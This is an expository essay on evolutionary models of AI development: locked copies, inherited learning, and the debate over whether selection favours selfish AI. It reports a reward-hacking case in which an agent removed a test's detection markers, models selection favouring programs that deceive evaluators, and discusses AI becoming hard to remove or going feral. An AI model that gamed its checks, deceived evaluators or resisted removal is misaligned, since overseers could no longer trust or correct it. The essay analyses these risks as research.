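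One possible safeguard is to give every program a minimum chance, $\eta$, of designing a successor as fit as itself. A program could do this by sometimes proposing itself. Harris proves that the population's long-run growth factor is then at least $\eta$ times the highest fitness that any descendant can reach. This guarantee is weak, because if $\eta$ is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 2, the growth factor could be as low as 0.2. A copy that behaves just like the original also designs worse successors most of the time, so the high fitness can be lost again in every generation.

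### Locked copies

A locked copy prevents this loss because it produces only identical copies, which have the same fitness. Harris assumes that every program produces a locked copy of itself with probability at least $\eta$, and that the fitness of reachable programs has a finite upper limit. Under these assumptions, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value, $f^*$, and locked copies take over.

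Locking reverses the outcome of the earlier example. Suppose a tenth of every program's successors are locked copies. In the first generation, A leaves 0.15 units of locked copies, which keep A's fitness of 1.5. By the ninth generation these have grown to 3.84 units, compared with 3.38 for everything else, and their share keeps rising. A's original design now wins, even though all its other descendants are less fit than B's.

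The general proof compares growth rates. At most a share $1-\eta$ of an unlocked program's successors are unlocked, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most $(1-\eta)f^*$ per generation. A population of locked copies of a sufficiently good program grows faster. Locked programs never produce unlocked ones, so the unlocked share can't recover.

The theorem gives no timescale for this, and it could be very long. If $\eta$ is one in a thousand and both groups are already growing as fast as they can, the ratio of locked to unlocked programs takes almost 700 generations to double. At one generation every three months, that is more than 170 years.

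A chatbot is a locked copy only if its developer allows it no successor except an identical copy and keeps giving that copy resources at the same rate. Being able to copy its weights exactly isn't enough, because if the developer asks the chatbot to design a successor, it will probably design something different.

### Which old designs last

Locked copies may take over as a group even as each design becomes rare. Harris describes a main line of programs with fitnesses of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each of which also produces locked copies. Mean fitness approaches 1, though no program reaches it. A locked copy of any program is less fit than copies of later ones, so its share eventually falls to zero.

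This can take so long that the population consists mostly of old designs. If a tenth of each program's successors are locked, the most common design is the 26th in the main line in generation 100 and the 92nd in generation 1,000. The newest design makes up less than 0.1% of the population in generation 100. Old designs last longest when improvements become small. By generation 100, each new design is only slightly fitter than the last, while the main line loses a tenth of its successors to locking every generation.

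If a locked copy has the highest reachable fitness, $f^*$, its line's share of the population never shrinks, because the line grows by a factor of $f^*$ per generation and the population as a whole can't grow faster. Harris's theorems imply different outcomes depending on whether such a program exists.

| Reachable fitness | Locked copies as a group | Locked copies of one particular design |
|---|---|---|
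| Has a highest value, which some program reaches | Take over | Last only if their fitness is the highest |
| Has a limit that programs approach but never reach | Take over | Eventually die out |
| Has no limit | Keep at least a share $\eta$, but need not take over | Eventually die out |

If fitness has no upper limit, locking can't protect an old design, because a much fitter one will always appear eventually. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1,000 grow a thousandfold every generation, but a line whose fitness eventually passes a million will still outgrow them.

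Fit programs may not even be a majority of the population. Harris imagines a main line whose fitness rises extremely quickly, where 5% of each program's successors are locked copies, 5% are the next program in the line, and the other 90% have a fitness of zero. The newest program always has so many successors that they far outnumber everything older. Mean fitness grows without limit, yet about 90% of the population in every generation can't reproduce.

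These infertile programs leave no descendants, but infertility persists because fertile programs keep producing infertile ones, much as recurrent mutation maintains a harmful gene variant. The growth rule for lineages doesn't apply to such a trait, because new carriers can arise from parents that lack it.

### Fitness, usefulness and deception

Fitness in this model is whatever earns a program's descendants more computing power, which may not be what makes the program useful. Harris proves that if average usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and stays within limits, the expected usefulness of the whole population approaches the average usefulness of programs with maximum fitness. The proof also assumes locking and bounded fitness. The result fails if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, because the expected outcome may then depend on the few programs below maximum fitness, even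 if nearly all the others have reached it.

Harris also considers programs that gain fitness by deceiving the people who evaluate them. Each program has a capability component and a deception component, and its fitness is their sum:

$$f=f_C+f_D$$

Capability and deception, the two components of fitness, are independent. A program can combine any level of one with any level of the other, and a deceptive program is as good as an honest one at designing capable successors. With locking and bounded fitness, mean fitness approaches its highest reachable value. Because fitness is the sum of the two components, both must approach their own maximum, so selection favours deception as well as capability.

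Even a small fitness gain from deception can let deceptive programs outgrow honest ones. If the best honest program has a fitness of 10 and deception adds 0.1, locked copies of an equally capable deceptive program grow 1% faster, so the ratio of deceptive to honest copies doubles about every 70 generations. Raising the reward for capability would slow this effect but wouldn't remove the advantage.

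The result depends heavily on whether capability and deception can vary independently. Suppose capability can contribute up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 2. If every combination is possible, the best total is 12, with both at their maximum. But if each unit gained through deception reduces capability's contribution by two, the best total is 10, with no deception. Capability and deception could also increase together, since a more capable AI may be better at deceiving people. Selection for capability would then increase deception even without a separate reward for it.

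Harris also assumes that deception helps. An evaluator who catches a program deceiving people can deny it further resources, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for trying to deceive researchers. The component $f_D$ is therefore better understood as the average gain from deception minus the losses from being caught. Selection would favour deception only if that average were positive, and it would favour the forms that evaluators miss.

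### Changing standards and small populations

Locked copies succeed in Harris's model only because a program's fitness never changes. In practice, fitness depends on rivals and on evaluators' standards. GPT-4o's weights stayed the same, but OpenAI stopped offering it in ChatGPT as most of its use shifted to newer models.

Standards can also evolve along with the systems they judge. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which an AI reviewer gives early feedback on programming agents and evolves with them. A locked copy that did well under an early reviewer might do badly under a later one. Deceptive tricks could also stop working, although a changed reviewer might have new weaknesses to exploit.

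The model also treats populations as if they could be divided into ever smaller fractions. Suppose the best reachable design requires ten one-in-a-hundred choices in a row. In the model, a share of about $10^{-20}$ of the successors makes all ten, and with locking this share eventually grows to dominate the population. In a real population of a few thousand programs, probably none would ever make all ten.

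Chance matters even more in a population as small as a company's current range of models. If five models each have a 5% chance of producing a locked copy in a given generation, there is a 77% chance that none does. All five designs could then disappear, even though the theorem would guarantee their copies a share of the next generation. Harris's results are therefore more relevant to large populations of cheap agents than to a handful of expensive models.

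### What changes when lineages can learn from each other

Programs in Harris's model don't communicate and can't change how they design successors in response to other programs, which rules out horizontal transmission. Harris acknowledges this limitation, and also that lineages in the model don't merge or behave strategically toward each other.

Without copying, the share of the population in A's lineage would fall to zero, but even one exchange of designs could prevent this. Suppose that from the fifth generation onwards, A's descendants copy what makes B's descendants fitter, raising their own fitness to 1.1. The two lineages then grow at the same rate, and A's keeps 51% of the population indefinitely. If A's lineage starts copying only in the twentieth generation, it keeps 20%.

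A's lineage exponent would rise from 1.0 to 1.1 in either case, even though A had not changed. A program's exponent can be fixed only if its descendants' designs don't depend on which other programs exist. With copying, the exponent describes how the lineage does in a particular population, and if one lineage took over, traits from other lineages could still survive in it.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of transfer part of the design process. The system keeps a family tree of programming agents and records how each one handled its test tasks. When an agent fails a task that an agent from another lineage has solved, the system can show it both attempts. The failing agent then looks for something useful in the successful attempt and adapts it to its own code, without copying the other agent's files.

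The comparison helps because it narrows down the possible faults. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, an agent solves a task only if several features of its code are correct. Suppose an agent fails a task that needs four features, and only one of them is faulty. A random guess finds the fault a quarter of the time. If comparison with a successful agent rules out two, the chance rises to a half. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful correction more likely, provided the evidence is sound.

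Their system raised the score of agents running on a small Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot, a set of 225 programming tasks, without changing the model's weights. The code that evolved around Qwen also worked with another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it scored 96.9%. The improvement can't all be due to learning across lineages, because the system also lets agents learn from one of their own failures or compare several of their own attempts.

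The system records each new agent as a child of the agent whose code it modified, even if the key improvement came from another lineage. Its family tree therefore has the same shape as Harris's but leaves out some of what agents inherit. Group-Evolving Agents, another system described in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, combines material from several branches. If an agent counts as a descendant of two branches, it adds to the share of both, so their shares can total more than 100% and one branch can take over without the other dying out.

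Designers can also draw on earlier generations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) introduced a system that starts with a single agent, builds an archive and chooses parents from it. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends it by giving the designing agent access to the whole archive, including test results, so that it can propose changes whose benefits may appear many generations later. An archived agent can become a parent again after many generations with no running copies, whereas in Harris's tree each program appears in only one generation and its design can last only through copies that keep winning resources.

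## Whether learning lets an older lineage survive instead of being replaced

When customers' needs change, a developer can drop a line of models that no longer suits them or retrain it until it does. The models in service may end up behaving the same either way, but the older lineage survives only if the developer retrains it.

Retraining can save a lineage because descendants inherit what their ancestors learned. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that artificial organisms would evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control and so have a Lamarckian component. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT (November 2026), quantifies this idea with a model that compares how quickly a population adjusts to a changed environment through selection alone, through selection and inherited learning, and through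 both combined with self-directed search.

### Growth regret

In the model, each member of a population chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. Members that choose the successful action all leave the same number of offspring, and the rest leave none. For AI, a generation is one cycle of improvement. For example, a coding assistant might either start work at once or ask questions first, and customers might reward one habit in some cycles and the other in the rest.

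In any generation, the same action succeeds for everyone, so a lineage whose members all choose alike will die out the first time they are wrong. Suppose that starting at once succeeds in 80% of generations and asking first succeeds in the other 20%. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Alignment by Socialization* that a lineage then grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its members start at once and 20% ask first. Each member succeeds only 68% of the time on average, compared with 80% if it always started at once, but some members succeed in every generation.

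The best behaviour for a lineage is therefore to match the environment. If the first action succeeds with probability $p$, and a share $f$ of the lineage chooses it, the growth that the lineage loses through a mismatch is its growth regret:

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Regret is zero when $f$ equals $p$. If $p$ is 0.6 and $f$ is 0.4, regret is 0.081, so a perfectly matched lineage typically gains about 8% per generation on the lineage with $f$ at 0.4.

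A population's regret depends only on its average behaviour, so it can fall either because a better lineage has taken over or because the existing one has changed. The Price equation separates these two causes into a selection term and a transmission term, respectively.

### Three ways to adapt

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the first action's success rate rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One member in 10,000 belongs to what they call the adapted lineage, which already behaves in the way that is best after the change. The rest belong to an older lineage that still chooses the first action 40% of the time.

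Under selection alone, neither lineage changes its behaviour. With inherited learning, the older lineage closes a tenth of its remaining gap in each generation, so its behaviour moves from 0.40 to 0.42, then to 0.438. With search, it first creates a variant of itself that closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a half. Learning then closes a tenth of what remains.

The table gives the averages from 200,000 simulations, along with the long-run rate at which regret declines.

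| | Selection alone | With inherited learning | With learning and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | 0.162 | 0.211 | 0.824 |
| Generations until 10% of the regret remains | 125 | 11 | 3.4 |
| Generations until 1% remains | 145 | 22 | 6.2 |
| Generations until 0.1% remains | 160 | 33 | 9.0 |

An adaptation rate of $\kappa$ means that regret eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\kappa}$ per generation, which is about 15% for selection alone, 19% with learning and 56% with search. The three rates are

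$$\kappa_D=2\Delta,\qquad \kappa_L=-2\ln(1-\lambda),\qquad \kappa_A=\kappa_L+2G$$

Here $\Delta$ is the older lineage's initial regret (0.081), $\lambda$ is the share of the gap that learning closes, and $G$ measures the average progress from search. The factor of two appears because regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts regret to a quarter.

The first two rates are similar, yet selection alone takes more than six times as long to cut regret to 1%. Most of that time passes while the adapted lineage is still too rare to affect the average. Learning avoids this wait because the common lineage itself improves. Learning would also work if no system had the right behaviour at the start, in which case selection alone would have nothing to spread.

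Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. At 1%, learning needs 223 generations to reach the same target. Extra search has diminishing returns. If the older lineage makes ten variants per generation and an evaluator picks the best, the time to reach the target falls only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because no variant can close more than half the gap.

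### What happens to the older lineage

Lo and Zhao prove that inherited learning limits how far the two lineages' shares can shift, but they do not report the shares. The following figures are derived from their equations.

The adapted lineage starts with odds of 1 to 9,999 against the older one. In generation $t$, those odds change by a factor of $0.6/f_t$ if the first action succeeds and $0.4/(1-f_t)$ if it fails, where $f_t$ is the older lineage's behaviour in that generation.

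Under selection alone, $f_t$ stays at 0.4, so the factors are always 1.5 and two thirds. Ten typical generations contain six successes and four failures, which multiply the odds by 2.25. At that pace, the adapted lineage reaches half the population after about 114 generations. By generation 300, only about one member in 3.7 million belongs to the older lineage, and in any real population that lineage would have died out.

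With inherited learning, both factors approach 1 as the older lineage improves. By generation 22 they are 1.03 and 0.95, so it hardly matters any more which lineage a member belongs to. The adapted lineage's average gain in each generation, on a logarithmic scale, is the older lineage's regret. Adding up these gains over all future generations gives its total advantage:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}R_{0.6}\!\left(0.6-0.2\times0.9^{t}\right)\approx0.425,\qquad e^{0.425}\approx1.53$$

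The adapted lineage's odds therefore typically rise by only about half, taking it from 0.010% of the population to 0.015%, and then stop rising. Luck makes little difference, because even if the first action succeeded in every generation, the odds would rise about 40 times and the older lineage would still make up 99.6% of the population. With search as well as learning, the odds typically rise by only about a sixth.

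The older lineage survives but loses its old behaviour. By generation 22, 58% of its members choose the first action, and by generation 50, 59.9% do. An observer who measured only behaviour would think that the adapted lineage had taken over, even though tracing descent would show almost no change. Real retraining may leave more of the old behaviour in place, as the tests of Claude's conduct in unfamiliar situations suggested.

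Learning removes most of the difference in fitness between the two lineages, so their shares of the population stay close to what they were when learning began, and the older lineage doesn't regain what it has lost. If the two had started with half the population each, the adapted one would typically end up with about 60%. In Harris's terms, both would then have the same lineage exponent, and neither would take over.

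This outcome depends on the adapted lineage starting out rare and on the older lineage learning reasonably fast. If the older lineage closed 1% of the gap per generation, the adapted lineage's odds would typically rise about 58-fold, but it would still make up only 0.6% of the population. The older lineage would typically lose its majority only if it closed less than about 0.44% of the gap per generation.

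### Learning that descendants do not inherit

If members of the older lineage still close a tenth of the gap during their lives but their offspring start again at 0.40, every generation behaves as if its $f$ were 0.42. By the same equations, the adapted lineage then reaches half the population after about 141 generations instead of 114. Learning that isn't inherited makes replacement take about a quarter longer but doesn't prevent it.

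In *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026), Wu, Li and Yu tested the value of inheritance in a simulation with births and deaths. Individuals on a 32-by-32 grid could rest, harvest a resource that grew back, or divide. They learned which action paid off in each situation and passed on part of what they had learned. In one experiment, the researchers stopped inherited updates, then either kept or erased newborns' inherited preferences. The population filled at least 95% of the grid for a sustained period in all 20 runs with the preferences, but in only 6 of 20 without them. Making newborns learn four times as fast recovered much of the loss, so inheritance seems to have helped mainly by sparing newborns from relearning.

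Inheriting the parent's exact preferences mattered less than this suggests. In a related experiment, Wu, Li and Yu randomised which actions the inherited changes favoured, but the changes still applied in the same situations. The population still filled the grid in 18 of 20 runs, though it took about three times as long on average. The simulation had no already adapted rival lineage, so it shows that inherited learning can help a population establish itself, but not that it can prevent replacement.

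Learning can also change what a population inherits, even if individuals don't pass on what they learn. This is called the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, demonstrated it with a puzzle of 20 switches, in which a combination is useful only if every switch is correct. An individual's genes set some switches correctly and others incorrectly, and leave the rest for it to guess. It can make up to 1,000 guesses, and it has more offspring if it finds the right combination sooner.

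The switches have more than a million combinations, so without learning, almost every individual fails and selection has few differences in success to act on. With learning, an individual born with ten correct switches and ten open ones has a 62% chance of finding the answer. One born with fifteen correct and five open needs only 32 guesses on average. Individuals born with more correct switches therefore have more offspring, and correct genes spread, although parents never pass on the combinations they discovered.

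The simulation had 1,000 individuals. According to *How to Shift Bias*, their average fitness after 50 generations was about 11.6 out of a possible 20 with learning, and would have been about 1 without it. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) ran the same procedure until every individual had the same genes. Learning made the population a million times more likely to settle on the correct combination.

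Some researchers dispute how far this result applies outside the puzzle. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) calls the apparent speeding up of evolution an illusion with computational roots. It also distinguishes two steps in the Baldwin Effect. First, individuals that can learn a useful trait do better. Then the genes change so that the trait needs less learning. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* explains the second step by the disadvantage of slow learning. For example, an animal that is slow to learn to walk is more likely to die young, so selection favours bodies that make walking easier to learn.

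The closest equivalent of the Baldwin effect in AI would be a developer that trains every new model from random weights but keeps whichever training recipe teaches a skill fastest. The recipes would improve even though no model inherited another's learning. *Instrumental succession* compares pretraining to both Lamarckian inheritance and the Baldwin effect, since what people have learned ends up in the text and then in the model. The Lamarckian comparison seems better because the new model receives the learned material itself, while in the Baldwin effect only the ability to learn it is inherited.

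The Baldwin effect could not help the older lineage survive in Lo and Zhao's model, because all its members inherit the same behaviour and the same ability to learn. In a real lineage of AI models, some might learn faster than others. But the faster learners would have to spread before the adapted lineage did, whereas directly inherited learning improves every member at once.

### When learning aims at the wrong target

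A developer can retrain models only towards what its tests reward. Lo and Zhao give the example of an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was tested on whether it falsely claimed to have used tools. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect these false claims.

In their model, a mistaken evaluator leads the older lineage towards a target other than the best behaviour, while selection still depends on actual success. The lineage's score improves as quickly as before, but creating more variants only brings it to the wrong target sooner. Its true regret never reaches zero, so the adapted lineage keeps a small but permanent advantage.

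Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.60. The older lineage then gets rid of about 94% of its original regret and keeps the rest, a loss of 0.0051 per generation. To reach half the population, the adapted lineage must increase its odds 9,999 times, so the number of generations it needs is roughly

$$\frac{\ln 9999}{R_{0.6}(0.55)}\approx\frac{9.21}{0.0051}\approx1{,}800$$

This figure is also derived, and it ignores the adapted lineage's larger early gains. Including those gains for the version with learning but no search lowers the figure to about 1,700 generations, which is still more than 400 years at four generations a year.

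A smaller mistake lets the older lineage survive longer. With a target of 0.59, the same calculation shows it lasting about 44,000 generations. A lineage with a slight fault could stay dominant for a very long time, although its members would perform almost as well as possible. An evaluator that kept the target at 0.40 would leave the older lineage unchanged, and selection would replace it in about 114 generations.

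The correction eventually happens only if somebody has kept the adapted lineage and real success determines which lineages grow. Neither condition is certain for AI models. If a developer uses the same faulty test to train its models and to decide which ones to keep, it may discard the adapted lineage for scoring too low, leaving the older lineage with no rival that could replace it.

### If learning slows down or speeds up

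The older lineage in Lo and Zhao's model never becomes harder to teach, but real language models can. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models with more than 100 million parameters can lose the ability to adapt efficiently to new data after long training on ordinary text. Larger models kept this ability for longer, but the benefit grew more slowly than their size. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that too much pretraining can make later retraining less effective.

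If the older lineage learned normally for ten generations and then stopped, it would stay at about 0.53. The adapted lineage would then reach half the population after roughly 900 generations, by the same derivation. Learning that stops short hurts the older lineage more than slower learning does, because the remaining gap gives the adapted lineage a permanent advantage.

How quickly a lineage can change a habit also depends on how it weighs past experience. A learner with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 gives most weight to recent events. Brennan and colleagues calculate that it abandons an established habit within seven contrary experiences, however long it has had the habit. A learner that weighs all its experience equally needs about as many contrary experiences as it has had supporting ones, so a habit reinforced 1,000 times takes about 1,000 contrary experiences to reverse.

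If the older lineage's behaviour is an equally weighted average of what succeeded in every past generation, its prospects depend on how many of those generations came before the change. With 100 earlier generations, the adapted lineage typically rises to about a quarter of the population. With 1,000, the older lineage loses its majority about 130 generations after the change, hardly later than if it had learned nothing. These figures ignore random variation in what the lineage learns. A long memory makes replacement more likely when the environment changes, although it also makes good behaviour harder to train away.

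An older lineage could also become better at learning over time, which would give the adapted lineage even less time to gain on it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that many self-improving agents pass on better code or useful records while the rules for searching and accepting changes stay fixed. Other systems also revise the part that produces the improvements.

### Repeated changes and new entrants

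In the model, the environment changes only once. If it kept changing, inherited learning could leave each generation prepared for the wrong conditions. *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments* (de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen, 2026) compared simulated soft robots that inherited their parents' learned movements with robots that inherited only the settings their parents had before learning. Inherited learning helped on rough ground, even when the ground changed randomly between generations. A robot that could cross one rough surface could usually cross another.

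Inherited learning did harm when the robots had to reverse direction each generation and could not tell which way to go. A sensor that indicated the direction restored the benefit, and over several generations the robots learned to move both ways. De Bruin and colleagues conclude that inherited learning does worse only when changes are both conflicting and unpredictable.

A language model can use a user's instruction to tell situations apart, as these robots used their sensor. It can learn to start work at once for some customers and ask questions first for others without unlearning either habit. Lo and Zhao describe a lineage's behaviour with a single number, so in their account learning a new behaviour necessarily removes the old one. A lineage that can tell situations apart could adapt and keep its old behaviour for the cases where it still works.

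Lo and Zhao also leave out mutation, and no new lineages arrive after the start. Late arrivals would make little difference if better behaviour were their only advantage. If a newcomer with perfect behaviour appeared in generation 22, its odds would typically rise by only 0.4% in total, because the older lineage would already have learned most of what it needed. But a newcomer would keep its advantage however well the older lineage learned if it were much cheaper to run, or had an ability that retraining cannot add to the older models. Text-only models, for example, rarely gain vision through ordinary retraining.

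Newcomers can displace an older lineage without being better. If models from new developers replaced a random 1% of the population in each generation, a lineage that began as the whole population would make up only about half of it after 69 generations, even if it behaved perfectly throughout.

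## Whether selection would favour selfish AI systems

Selection favours whatever helps a lineage spread, which may not be what helps people. An AI model might win or keep users by being useful, by flattering them or by becoming hard to remove. Researchers disagree about which of these traits competition would reward, and whether it would eventually produce AI systems that spread at people's expense.

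### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for expecting such systems comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, bases it on premises about both evolution and competition:

1. AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they will adopt the most effective systems and hand them more and more decisions, even at some cost to safety.
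3. This competition will weaken people's deliberate control over which systems spread, and natural selection may then become a dominant force in AI development.
4. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the circumstances in which it favours altruism will not hold between AI systems and people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

Behaviour is called selfish here, whatever its motive, if it increases the spread of an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner. A lion that does this leaves more cubs of its own, though it need not want descendants or understand inheritance.

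By this definition, an AI system that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word to any trait that expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand. Such a broad definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming. A program that does what its buyer wants could count as selfish because it puts someone else out of work, even though people could still switch it off. Hendrycks warns of losing control of the future, but that would require systems that people cannot switch off or redirect.

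Hendrycks explains how competition could produce such systems without anyone intending it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has all of the first one's options and some extra ones, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will copy it. Or suppose one AI is easy to deactivate and another has become part of a company's daily operations. The company is more likely to deactivate the first, which leaves the other to spread.

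The history of AI provides some support for the premise about competition. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models have since surprised their developers with unplanned abilities. Developers accepted this loss of understanding because the newer systems performed better. But a system can be hard to understand without being selfish, so the trend shows only that competition can lead developers to give up one kind of safety.

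Hendrycks also considers why animals and people cooperate, and doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people from AI. Individuals often help those who can return the favour, but AI systems far more capable than people would have little to gain from them. Animals also help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping spreads if

$$rb>c$$

where $b$ is the benefit to the relative, $c$ is the cost to the helper, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. For full siblings $r$ is one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. Between an AI system and a person it is roughly zero, while between two copies of the same model it is one. Kin selection would therefore encourage AI systems to favour each other. Competition between groups would not help either if groups made up only of AI systems did better than mixed ones.

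More intelligent AI systems might also be more moral. Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Any of these might be true, but Hendrycks would not stake humanity's future on all three.

### Breeding docile animals

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Breeders often kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result.

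Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's argument relies on two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover every kind of selection, including breeding, but the tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Hendrycks sets this distinction aside, which is reasonable if the question is whether a population evolves. Boudry and Friederich argue that the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

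On one definition, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. AI models are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domestication does not make them safe, since some people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could similarly breed AI systems to kill.

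A gene can also be "selfish" in Dawkins's sense while the animal that carries it is not. The genes of cocker spaniels have spread because people like floppy ears and soft fur. Describing those genes as manipulating breeders adds nothing to this explanation. Likewise, the weights of a helpful model may spread to thousands of servers because the model does what people want.

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish. For evolution to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up over many generations of models without their designers noticing and selecting against it. This reply is only partly convincing, because training could produce a self-serving motive by accident, as Redwood Research's behavioural selection model allows, and selection could then make that motive common if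 it helped models pass tests.

The comparison with breeding fails if AI systems go feral, that is, if they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. In that case, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selfish systems could evolve and would be a grave danger. They add that intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Such a plan could still ignore people's interests.

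### Competition for customers

Even if people choose every model, competition could push them into choices none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich reply that some dangerous technologies became safer while companies and countries competed over them. Airlines and aircraft makers compete partly on safety because passengers care about it, and regulators set minimum standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power, once expected to grow more dangerous as suppliers cut costs, now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

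Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI differs from reactors and aircraft in two ways. A reactor has a fairly small number of well-understood ways to fail, while a general AI system has many, and engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand AI models. But Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. Their crops sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes, but blind breeding did not make the plants selfish.

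These examples also show that breeding depends on failures affecting customers and being reversible. People who ate a poisonous potato fell ill, and growers could go back to an older variety. Airline passengers are customers, so an airline that endangers them loses business. An AI model could harm people who never bought it, or fail in a way that its developer cannot reverse. Competition for customers gives a developer less reason to prevent these failures unless the law makes the developer pay for the harm.

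The economist Tyler Cowen is also fairly optimistic about selection by customers. In the Marginal Revolution post *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure*, he contrasts choosing a model with choosing a mate. A woman who prefers unfaithful men may have unfaithful sons, who spread her genes widely even though the preference harms her. A customer who prefers one company's model helps pay for the company's next model, but will buy that one only if the first was satisfactory. Cowen therefore expects selection for usefulness and some selection for flattery, but nothing comparable to the preference for unfaithful men.

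Cowen's main exception is military buyers, who may pay for models that are good at killing people but also value obedience very highly. Cowen therefore thinks the danger comes more from evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders than from the models' own tendencies, and suggests that a large consumer market might be a useful counterweight.

Cowen's argument works best for qualities that customers can judge. Hendrycks lists appearing useful separately from being useful, because both lead people to adopt a model. Someone who asks for medical advice knows immediately whether the answer was pleasant to read, but may not find out for years whether it was good. The campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that customers can select for a trait they enjoy, whether or not it is good for them.

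### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the warning in *Evolvable AI*. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control.

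In the Tierra experiment, a small-scale ecosystem, simple programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody chose which should survive. Parasitic programs that exploited others evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites. People kept the experiment inside a closed environment, so it shows what uncontrolled selection can produce, but not that such programs could survive outside.

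Müller and colleagues think that some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still a form of breeding, because people chose the programming tests that determine which of the system's agents reproduce. Boudry is right that people set the standard, but the system generates variants and selects among them without a person approving each one, so human control is less direct than a dog breeder's.

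The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary points out that AI systems could inherit acquired traits, which is one reason they could evolve much faster than animals. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) compares AI systems with bacteria. A gene for antibiotic resistance can pass between unrelated bacteria, so a species can gain resistance without evolving it independently. Useful code or a learned skill could spread between AI lineages in a similar way.

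Boudry and Friederich use the same fact to argue that AI evolution is less Darwinian, because sharing mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection on any one of them. The spread of antibiotic resistance suggests that their argument is not very reassuring. Gene exchange makes bacterial family trees harder to draw, but it helps bacteria adapt. When lineages share traits, selection can act on a trait whichever lineage carries it.

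Müller and colleagues also question the comparison with breeding. Farmers have mostly selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect how easily people can control the animal. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, which gives it no way to resist control. An agent that can write software and use other computers has ways to resist, even if it has no tendency to use them.

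The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, hobbyists, companies and criminals can all modify and copy it. Müller and colleagues think this is more like an ecosystem than a farm. A developer might select for docility, but a social network might then prefer versions that hold people's attention, and a criminal might prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry answers that countless farmers bred crops and dogs without central control, and took them in many directions because they wanted different things. On this view, any harm would still come from what people wanted, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

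That distinction matters more for explaining the harm than for predicting it. If criminals keep the versions that best avoid detection, evasive models will become more common among criminals, whether or not anyone calls this breeding. Varied preferences would, however, make models less likely to all become selfish in the same way.

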